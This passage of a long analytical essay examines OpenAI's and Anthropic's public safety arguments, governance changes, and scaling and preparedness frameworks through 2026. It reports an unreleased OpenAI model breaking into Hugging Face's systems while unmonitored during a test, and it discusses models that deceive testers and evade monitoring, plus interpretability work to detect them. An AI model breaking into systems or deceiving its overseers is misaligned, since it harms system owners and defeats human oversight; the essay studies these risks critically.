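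The other argument is that a future AI might do something frightening on a small scale, such as killing a few people with a drone, and that governments and companies might then finally cooperate. Five years between that incident and the worst dangers would be enough for a useful response, but five months might not be. If faster work now lengthens that interval, it could be worth the time lost.

All these arguments involve giving up time now for a smaller amount later, and the loss can be large. Suppose that researchers would have 19 years with weak systems and one year with dangerous ones at the slower pace, but five years and three at the faster pace. The faster pace gains them two late years and loses them 14 early ones, so each late year has to be worth at least seven early ones. That could be true, since researchers can study dangerous behavior much better in systems that show it. But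 the alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to already had enough work to do on existing models. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also relies on companies and governments behaving well at the end, and if any of them doesn't, the early years will have been given up for no benefit.

Alexander nevertheless found OpenAI's promise to become careful later more believable than the same promise from an oil company, because there are real arguments for an AI company to change course at some point. OpenAI had also volunteered commitments that the public, and possibly the courts, could hold it to. He suggested thanking the company and asking for firmer ones that would settle in advance who decides that AGI is near and what happens next. He thought that if OpenAI followed through, it could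 go from "safety laggard to safety model", and other laboratories might follow its example.

That last hope is also the best reply to Alexander, since a company that stays back from the frontier gives up the chance to set an example there and to learn from the newest models. Some of Alexander's evidence also supports OpenAI. If rivals were only months behind, holding back in the early 2020s might have delayed dangerous AI by months instead of years. But Alexander also objected to OpenAI's founding in 2015. He held that it had wrecked the hope that DeepMind could work slowly and alone, without a race.

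### The profit cap

OpenAI said that its structure gave it the right incentives. It capped what shareholders could earn so that the pursuit of unlimited profit would not tempt it to deploy "something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The cap was also a way to share the benefits of AGI with society.

In his May 2025 letter, Altman announced that OpenAI would move to ordinary stock. He said the profit cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might eventually need trillions. Fortune (2025) reported Altman saying that easier access to capital would also help with acquisitions and "other normal things companies would do". OpenAI completed the change that October.

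Altman's explanation works for only one of the cap's two purposes. If many companies build AGI, no single one is likely to collect most of the wealth, so there is less need to make any of them share it. But competition makes it more tempting to deploy a dangerous system early, and Altman did not explain what would now keep companies from doing so. His explanation also weakens the 2023 note on timing. OpenAI had thought that moving fast would make coordination easier, but two years later there were many more companies to coordinate.

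### Nonprofit control

The 2023 post also relied on OpenAI's governing nonprofit, which could override the business and even cancel its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Nine months later, on November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid." Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had reviewed the draft of the post. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. So the board was not trying to stop a dangerous release, but the episode showed that directors with full legal authority could still have their decision reversed.

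OpenAI then proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business at all. Some investors had a financial reason to want this. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI had reportedly let them reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it did not shed the nonprofit's controls by certain deadlines. The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and OpenAI changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms:

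- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

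This is in some ways firmer than what OpenAI described in 2023, because the power to halt a release is explicit and two states are monitoring it. But the foundation's board may give up the Class N stock after giving California 21 days' notice, and the published terms include no power to cancel obligations to shareholders. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, welcomed the rule that puts the mission first on safety, but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other conflicts, such as those over lobbying.

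The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it supervises. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the stake as an advantage because the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the foundation can spend on philanthropy. But this also means that if the foundation halts an important release, it may reduce its own endowment. It could escape this conflict by selling its shares, since its control comes from the Class N stock and would survive the sale (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

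Many directors also sit on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards in July 2026 as it considered a stock market listing. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, who reviewed the 2023 draft, joined that board in September. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a seat on the committee, so he can now help to halt a release.

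It is unclear whether the foundation would ever do so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit structure, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

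### Audits and limits on computing

In 2023, OpenAI thought it important for developers like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised to say more later that year. Alexander guessed that OpenAI meant a new testing project at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. The 2025 agreements do not require an outside audit before a release, and the committee that can stop a release belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit. California may hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review major corporate transactions.

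OpenAI was more tentative about computing power, writing that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used to create new models. But in August 2025, Altman predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). OpenAI has since designed its own chip, which its finance chief describes as part of a single system in which better models create more demand and more use helps improve the system (Friar, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*). The chip runs finished models and does not train new ones, so a limit on training would not have ruled it out. However, data centers can do both, so a developer that wanted to honor such a limit would have to let others check how it divided its computing between the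 two.

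## March 2023: Anthropic's case for safety research on frontier models

About two weeks after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, explaining why it trains powerful models. Anthropic thought safety researchers had to work on the strongest systems, so it mainly defended building them. It wrote much less about why the public should get them, whereas OpenAI had mainly defended release.

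Anthropic had planned to release its systems from the start. In a May 2021 funding announcement, quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes *Anthropic AI*, it said it would build more capable and reliable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". *Core views* gives two arguments that bear on release: a developer needs practice at putting safety research into real systems quickly, and other developers have a reason to invest in safety methods if those methods also make models more useful. Both arguments are about developers, and Anthropic did not take up OpenAI's argument that society needs practice with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

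Money is probably a more important link between the research and the releases. Amodei told Perrigo, for the TIME profile *Inside Anthropic* (2024), that the Claude 3 model had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected frontier models that year to cost about $1 billion. A company that wants to study such models has to pay for them, and selling access is the obvious way to raise the money. If sales fund the research, a release supports it even when neither the company nor the public learns anything from the release.

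### Why safety research might need the strongest models

Anthropic thought scientists make slow progress without close contact with what they study. Researchers who only theorize may work for years on problems that never arise. For instance, AI researchers had long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck in poor solutions and fail to learn, but they did not foresee the networks' real weaknesses.

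This is an argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that the experiments must use large models. Anthropic gave four reasons for that:

- Researchers may be unable to make progress on problems that appear only near human level until they have a system that capable.
- Large models are needed for constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and for debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.
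- Researchers care mostly about future models, so they need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could supply this.

Not all of these reasons require a company to have the most capable models. Constitutional AI needs a sufficiently capable model, but that model can be a year old. Studying how safety changes with size requires models of many sizes, and a company one generation behind could observe most of the trend, though it could not check whether the trend continued in the newest model. Problems that appear near human level are a reason to have a system near that level once somebody can build one, which nobody could in March 2023. The need for evidence of danger is the best argument for keeping up with the leading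 developers, since a warning based on last year's model may come too late or not apply to this year's.

Anthropic added in a note that ordinary customer access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who study a model's inner workings or change its training need the model itself. This is a reason for safety researchers to work inside a frontier company, but they could work at an existing one, and Anthropic did not explain why it needed to found a new one.

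Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier, which would slow work it considered vital. It did not estimate how large either effect would be. Anthropic generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and it planned to commit publicly to training models beyond certain abilities only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

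Even pure safety research can speed up AI development. When Anthropic staff discussed *Core views* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed to Hyena, a new language model design from a Stanford laboratory that needs much less computation to process long texts. Its developers had written that their work would not have been possible without progress in understanding how models work inside, and they cited research in a series to which Anthropic contributes. An Anthropic employee replied that the company considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, and that it weighed the expected safety benefit of each publication against the risk of speeding up AI development, with a formal review for difficult cases. The procedure is sensible, but Anthropic thought it would be irresponsible to discuss the details, so outsiders could not judge how well it worked.

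### Three scenarios

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It described three scenarios and planned for each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are already largely sufficient, and a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The main risks are misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's safety work would matter less, though it could help people benefit from AI sooner. The company might turn to helping policymakers.

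In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and would spread those methods to other developers. It expected its research to matter most in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect as much evidence of this as possible and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation was nearly this bad, it might instead support a halt to AI progress while researchers concentrated on safety. The company wrote that it should always act as if it might be in one of these two scenarios until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

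*Core views* gave no probabilities. In the LessWrong discussion, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research on models' inner workings, wrote that views within the company averaged out to roughly equal odds for each scenario, with "no real empirical evidence" so far to favor one. He added that a roughly one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was terrifying, and that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it.

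He also said that Anthropic's research was, for the time being, more invested in the optimistic scenarios. The company thought its work there might raise the odds of success from, say, 20% to 30%. Simple safety methods were also a starting point for harder research, since a crucial danger in many pessimistic scenarios is that such methods seem to work and then fail. Researchers need models trained with those methods before they can study that failure.

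One commenter objected that this approach makes sense for research projects but not for the decision to train larger models. A laboratory can put some researchers on easy problems and others on hard ones, but it must either train the next model or not. Training it may be fine in the optimistic scenario but reckless in the pessimistic one. The commenter also suspected that assigning the scenarios equal odds let the company answer any objection to scaling by appealing to a different scenario. This criticism is strong because Anthropic did not say what evidence would move it from one scenario to another, or how much would be enough for it to stop.

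Another commenter pointed out a problem that arises when several groups make the same decision separately. Suppose ten companies estimate the risk of building a dangerous system, and their estimates differ only by chance. If nine decide against it and the most optimistic one goes ahead, the system still gets built. A company that is more willing to build than other careful people should therefore suspect that it has underestimated the risk. Anthropic's internal debates, which Olah described as lively, don't remove this problem if people who join an AI company are already more optimistic than those who refuse to.

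### When the worst case looks like the best

Anthropic warned that the worst case may look like the best case until very late. This points to a serious difficulty with its plan, especially since it also thought the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot".

This is awkward because a good test result can make the worst case more likely. In an invented example, each scenario starts with a chance of one in three, and a new model takes a hard set of tests of its behavior. In the optimistic scenario, the model always passes because it is safe. In the pessimistic scenario, it always passes because it has learned to deceive its testers. In the intermediate scenario, it has flaws that the tests reveal half the time. If the model passes, the chances of the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios both rise to 40%, and the chance of the intermediate one falls to 20%.

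Anthropic's best hope is that models will try to deceive people before they can do it well. Olah suggested that researchers might then catch a smaller model, or a large one early in training, making clumsy attempts. Researchers could also deliberately supervise weak models less closely, see whether bad behavior develops, and measure how it changes with the model's ability and the amount of supervision.

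This argument depends on dangerous properties developing gradually. Anthropic staff said they tended to expect "a bit of continuity", because even the abrupt changes researchers had seen usually happened over roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. They added that some changes happen quite fast during training, and that they could not rule out extremely abrupt ones.

Anthropic expected the computing power behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or tenfold every 20 months. That might be long enough to notice a problem if developers trained and tested many models in that time. But if a company uses ten times as much computing power for each new generation, a dangerous ability could be absent from one model and fully developed in the next. The argument for studying frontier models therefore also supports taking small steps between them, though Anthropic did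 not promise to do so.

*Core views* therefore leaves the assumption about warning time open, which weakens the case for working at the frontier. Anthropic wanted large models partly because they differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, but this unpredictability also makes it harder to know in advance whether the next model is safe to train.

The commenter who objected to scaling proposed stopping to study the models that already existed. In at least one published example, a model went from almost no success at adding three-digit numbers to about 80% after a slight increase in size. The commenter wanted researchers to learn to explain and predict such harmless jumps first, including those between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and then apply the lessons to frightening ones. Someone who returned to the discussion in 2026 called this a sad missed opportunity. Researchers could once have studied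 abilities as simple as arithmetic, this person argued, but the next improvements would probably be vague and hard to measure, which made the work much harder and perhaps impossible. Anthropic would presumably reply that lessons from weaker models might not carry over, but that is also a reason to doubt how much researchers can learn about later models from its current ones.

### The bet on reading a model's internal workings

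If a deceptive model behaves like a safe one, researchers need evidence other than behavior to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a neural network's calculations into steps that people can understand. It hoped eventually to inspect a model much as a programmer reviews code, and either find what was unsafe or provide strong guarantees of safety. It thought distinguishing the best case from the worst would be very difficult with interpretability and almost impossible with other methods.

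In the invented example, suppose that interpretability researchers have a test that catches deceptive models 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing in the model that passed the behavioral tests, the chance of the pessimistic scenario falls from 40% to about 12%. But to find out whether the test is this good, researchers need models that they already know to be deceptive. Anthropic planned to create some by training harmful traits into small models too weak to be dangerous. This is a good way to practice, but a detector that finds a trait researchers put there may still miss one that a much stronger model developed by itself.

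By 2023, Anthropic had had some success interpreting small language models. Large networks were harder, partly because they store more concepts than they have artificial neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers identified millions of "features", combinations of neurons that represent individual concepts, inside a version of Claude. They could change the model's behavior by switching these features on and off. Olah told Perrigo that the bet was "now starting to pay off". During 2025, the researchers traced some of the steps between a question and a model's answer, and Anthropic began to include interpretability in its safety tests before release. By 2026, these methods could provide useful evidence about a model, but they were far from a full review of its workings and could not guarantee its safety. Researchers could list the features they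 had found, but the list did not show whether they had found all the important ones.

In April 2023, Andy Matuschak wrote in *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, that he found the results interesting but doubted the field was moving fast enough to help in time. The field has since progressed faster than his doubts might suggest, but the models have also improved quickly. Judging whether the bet is succeeding would require comparing the two rates, and *Core views* contains no schedule for either.

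Anthropic therefore gave more support for the assumption about course correction in the intermediate scenario than in the pessimistic one. For the intermediate scenario, it cited evidence that earlier safety methods had made later ones possible, as learning from human feedback had for Constitutional AI. For the pessimistic scenario, it asserted that an alarm could lead the world's institutions to stop dangerous development. It did not say who would receive the warning, what they would find convincing or how long they would take to act. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he wanted to be able to show officials "very strong evidence" of danger if safety proved nearly impossible, but that such a warning would not yet be credible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still favored limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, so late evidence would delay the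 stronger rules.

### The first Claude

*Core views* says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It says Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude by March 2023 because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime.

Amodei later explained the delay mainly by how rivals might react to a release. According to NDTV, he said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. He thought the world had "probably" gained a few months, though Anthropic lost its chance to lead the consumer market.

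The delay is evidence of restraint, since Anthropic gave up something valuable. It also shows how little time one company can gain by waiting. According to Perrigo, ChatGPT launched about three months after Amodei's decision. Even a longer wait could have postponed the race only until someone else released a comparable product. OpenAI had also gained only months from its staged release of GPT-2. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right choice, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

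Anthropic said it ended the delay because the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed. It did not report that a year of research had shown Claude to be safe enough. Its reason makes sense if the purpose of waiting was to avoid pushing rivals forward, because a model hardly better than theirs gives them little new reason to hurry. But under this rule, the least patient leading company sets the schedule for everyone. A model with a hidden flaw becomes acceptable to release when a competitor catches up, even if nobody has found the flaw.

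A company that trains a strong model and keeps it private may still speed up its competitors if word gets out, which is a weakness in the frontier-research argument. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that keeping quiet was still much better than a public launch and that OpenAI was responsible for its own decision to release ChatGPT.

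*Core views* contains little else about competitors. Anthropic warned that fast progress might trigger races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. It wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected and "not the ones we hope for". This treats the pace of AI as outside the company's control. Yet in the same document, Anthropic said that members of its founding team had worked out how to make AI better by making it larger, and had led the effort to train GPT-3. It gave no argument for its assumption that others would keep building at much the same speed whatever it did. The delayed release of the first Claude later gave some support to the idea that rivals would not wait, but Anthropic had delayed it because it feared that a release would make them go faster.

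### Incentives and other developers

Matuschak found *Core views* "awfully unpersuasive" as an answer to AI risk. His main complaint was that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needed a detailed defense. He also saw no account of how Anthropic would affect other laboratories, why they would pay attention to its safety research, or how it would deal with governments. He asked why people should trust the company instead of calling for a complete halt to its work.

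He overstated his case when he wrote that Anthropic's account of risk ignored bad people doing bad things, since the company had listed intentional misuse among the main dangers in its optimistic scenario. On LessWrong, Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, also answered the question about governments. Clark said the team had left its work out of an already long post. He described briefing policymakers on how AI systems improve with scale and working with the US standards institute NIST on ways to measure the systems' safety.

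Anthropic answered the question about incentives later. Amodei told Perrigo that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do. He wanted Anthropic to change these incentives by starting a "race to the top", in which its example would pressure competitors to adopt similar safeguards. Clark said the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money".

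That bet is reasonable for failures that customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that does not invent figures or leak its data. But a customer has little reason to pay for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, especially if a rival sells a more capable model. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI think tank, warned in the same article that the profit motive could easily override voluntary safety policies, and called on governments to set rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause when it lacks the required safeguards, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

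By October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the incentives were much larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion. In his reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and the company said it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic had presented frontier models in 2023 mainly as something safety researchers needed to study, but now its commercial survival also depended on staying at the frontier. Acting on any finding that weighed against building the next model would therefore be far more expensive than in 2023.

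### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Critics have also accused Anthropic of advancing the frontier after leading people to believe it would not. In *Core views*, the company promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced abilities, but some people believed it had a firmer policy. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. In the LessWrong discussion of *Core views*, a commenter said an employee had told them that the company wanted to stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race.

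In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3. According to Perrigo, it was by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public, though newer versions of GPT-4 outscored it on a number of tests. That June, Anthropic said its Claude 3.5 Sonnet surpassed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched a month earlier (Fortune, 2024). Whether or not Claude 3 was ahead, a company that matches or beats the leader within weeks is no longer waiting for the gap to narrow.

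Anthropic's staff have given different answers to the charge. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, wrote that he never understood the policy as a promise to stay behind. Before he joined, he took it to mean thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. He says his posts do not represent the company's position. Amodei and the senior employees who spoke to Perrigo saw no contradiction between caution and selling one of the most advanced systems, because they thought the dangers of AI were an empirical question, and that answering it required building and studying powerful models.

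That answer justifies having a strong model but not selling it, and Anthropic treated these as separate decisions with the first Claude. *Anthropic AI made the right call* offers a better defense of selling it. If OpenAI alone had the best product, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, whereas several comparable companies have to share the money and compete on price. Competition could therefore slow the leader down, but it could also draw more money into the industry and give each company a reason to release its next model sooner. The defense works only if the first effect is larger. OpenAI and Anthropic released models in quick succession in 2024, which suggests that competition was not slowing either company down.

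## 2023 to 2026: Safety frameworks and their clauses about rivals

In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to change course if AI became too dangerous, but neither named a result that would make it do so. They later tried to turn this promise into a rule by publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level, called a capability threshold.

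People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can agree on a rule like this, because it requires little of a company until a model becomes dangerous. GovAI notes that such frameworks also became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The rule protects people only if the tests detect a dangerous ability early enough and the company keeps following the rule once it becomes burdensome.

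### Cyberattack skill, from test to decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Learning from release works worst for these dangers. OpenAI acknowledges this in a note, which says that past deployments are an important source of information but that harms nobody has yet seen may need significant safeguards beforehand. The framework is therefore an exception to iterative deployment, for cases in which the first mistake could do too much harm.

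OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's skill at cyberattacks. In its terms, a model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at Critical creates a danger without precedent. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

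The path from test to decision has four steps:

1. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests with passing marks that it has set in advance. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on the model's ability.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer study by experts or outside testers.
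3. If the model has reached High, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and report how well the safeguards work. They have to consider both malicious users and a model that acts harmfully on its own.
4. The group recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.

The chief executive or designate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. Accounts differ on who does the daily work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

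The thresholds differ mainly in when safeguards become compulsory. At the High threshold, OpenAI may finish training the model under tighter security, but must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model reaches High for cyberattack skill, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. At Critical, safeguards become compulsory during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

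This division assumes that a High model is fairly safe while it stays inside the company. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that was supposed to warn of such harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had partly foreseen this problem, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But it tied the matching safeguards to large-scale internal use, which may not include a single test.

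*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, calls the High threshold for cyber vague and points out that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. It calls the Critical threshold extremely high, and says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its misuse safeguards work. It treats misuse of models offered through an API as less worrying, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for High-level misuse but offers little reassurance at Critical, where the first serious attack could be a catastrophe.

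OpenAI was vaguest about the Critical level. It wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needed, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had published no such update when it concluded in August 2026 that Astra, later its first Critical model, might have done so. The commitment to halt was real, but OpenAI could end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. It ended up writing that standard under pressure, while a valuable model was on hold.

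### How early the warning has to come

A test that detects a dangerous ability only once the model has it leaves no time to build safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this problem most precisely. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a positive result while models were still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, if a model narrowly missed the warning level, the next test would come before its successor became dangerous.

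The margin can still be short. Suppose a new model will receive ten times the effective compute of the last one, at a steady rate over 100 days, and the last model narrowly missed the warning level. The training run reaches the fourfold test on day 40 and the danger level on day 60, so staff have 20 days to prepare safeguards or stop the run. The calculation assumes that ability grows predictably with computing power, an assumption Anthropic doubted in *Core views*.

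The first version of Google DeepMind's framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training on a finished model. In 2025, the company replaced these intervals with an "alert threshold", a test result showing that a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of tests. Catching this in advance is the right goal, and the new approach allows for abilities that improve at different rates, but outsiders cannot check whether the company has set the threshold low enough.

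OpenAI sets no numerical margin. It tests models before each release that its framework covers, and earlier in development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. It promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. This may provide months of warning about a model that people will misuse after launch, but very little about one that becomes dangerous during training, when the warning depends on accurate forecasts. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

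The companies also differ on what happens if safeguards are not ready in time. OpenAI does not release a model rated High and stops developing one rated Critical. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it "may" put release or further development on hold. Anthropic originally made the strongest promise, to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026.

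### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

All three companies considered what to do if a competitor ignored the dangers they were guarding against. OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 framework, applies when another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, but only if:

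- it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than a general excuse about competition, because a rumor about a rival is not enough and OpenAI would have to tell the public what it was doing. But the last condition makes OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of a less careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be more protective. If another company then released a similar model that stopped only 10%, OpenAI could drop again. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met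 it.

OpenAI's clause also covers safeguards against both misuse and accidents, and it applies even to Critical models. A hacker who can already get expert help from a rival's model gains little from a second source, so relaxing a safeguard against that hacker might add little risk. But each poorly guarded model adds its own risk of an accident. If every such model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster by itself, running two instead of one nearly doubles the danger, however reckless the first developer was. The clause would be much easier to defend if OpenAI limited it to misuse.

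Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not explain how much weight the group gives this risk, or at what point OpenAI would have to meet the clause's conditions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, has no clause about rivals. Its highest cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and the framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But the company decides what is acceptable, so it could still take rivals into account.

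Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some measures do much less good unless the whole field applies them. This reasoning is plausible for protection against theft, since a government that cannot steal one company's model may steal a similar one from another. But Google DeepMind did not promise to announce a change or to stay more careful than the rival that prompted it.

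Anthropic's policy also had exceptions from the start. In 2023, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It went much further in the October 2024 version, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. So 16 months before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, that promise was already conditional on what competitors did.

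### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic kept the basic commitment when it revised the policy in 2024 and 2025.

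Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which had not formed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that a board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

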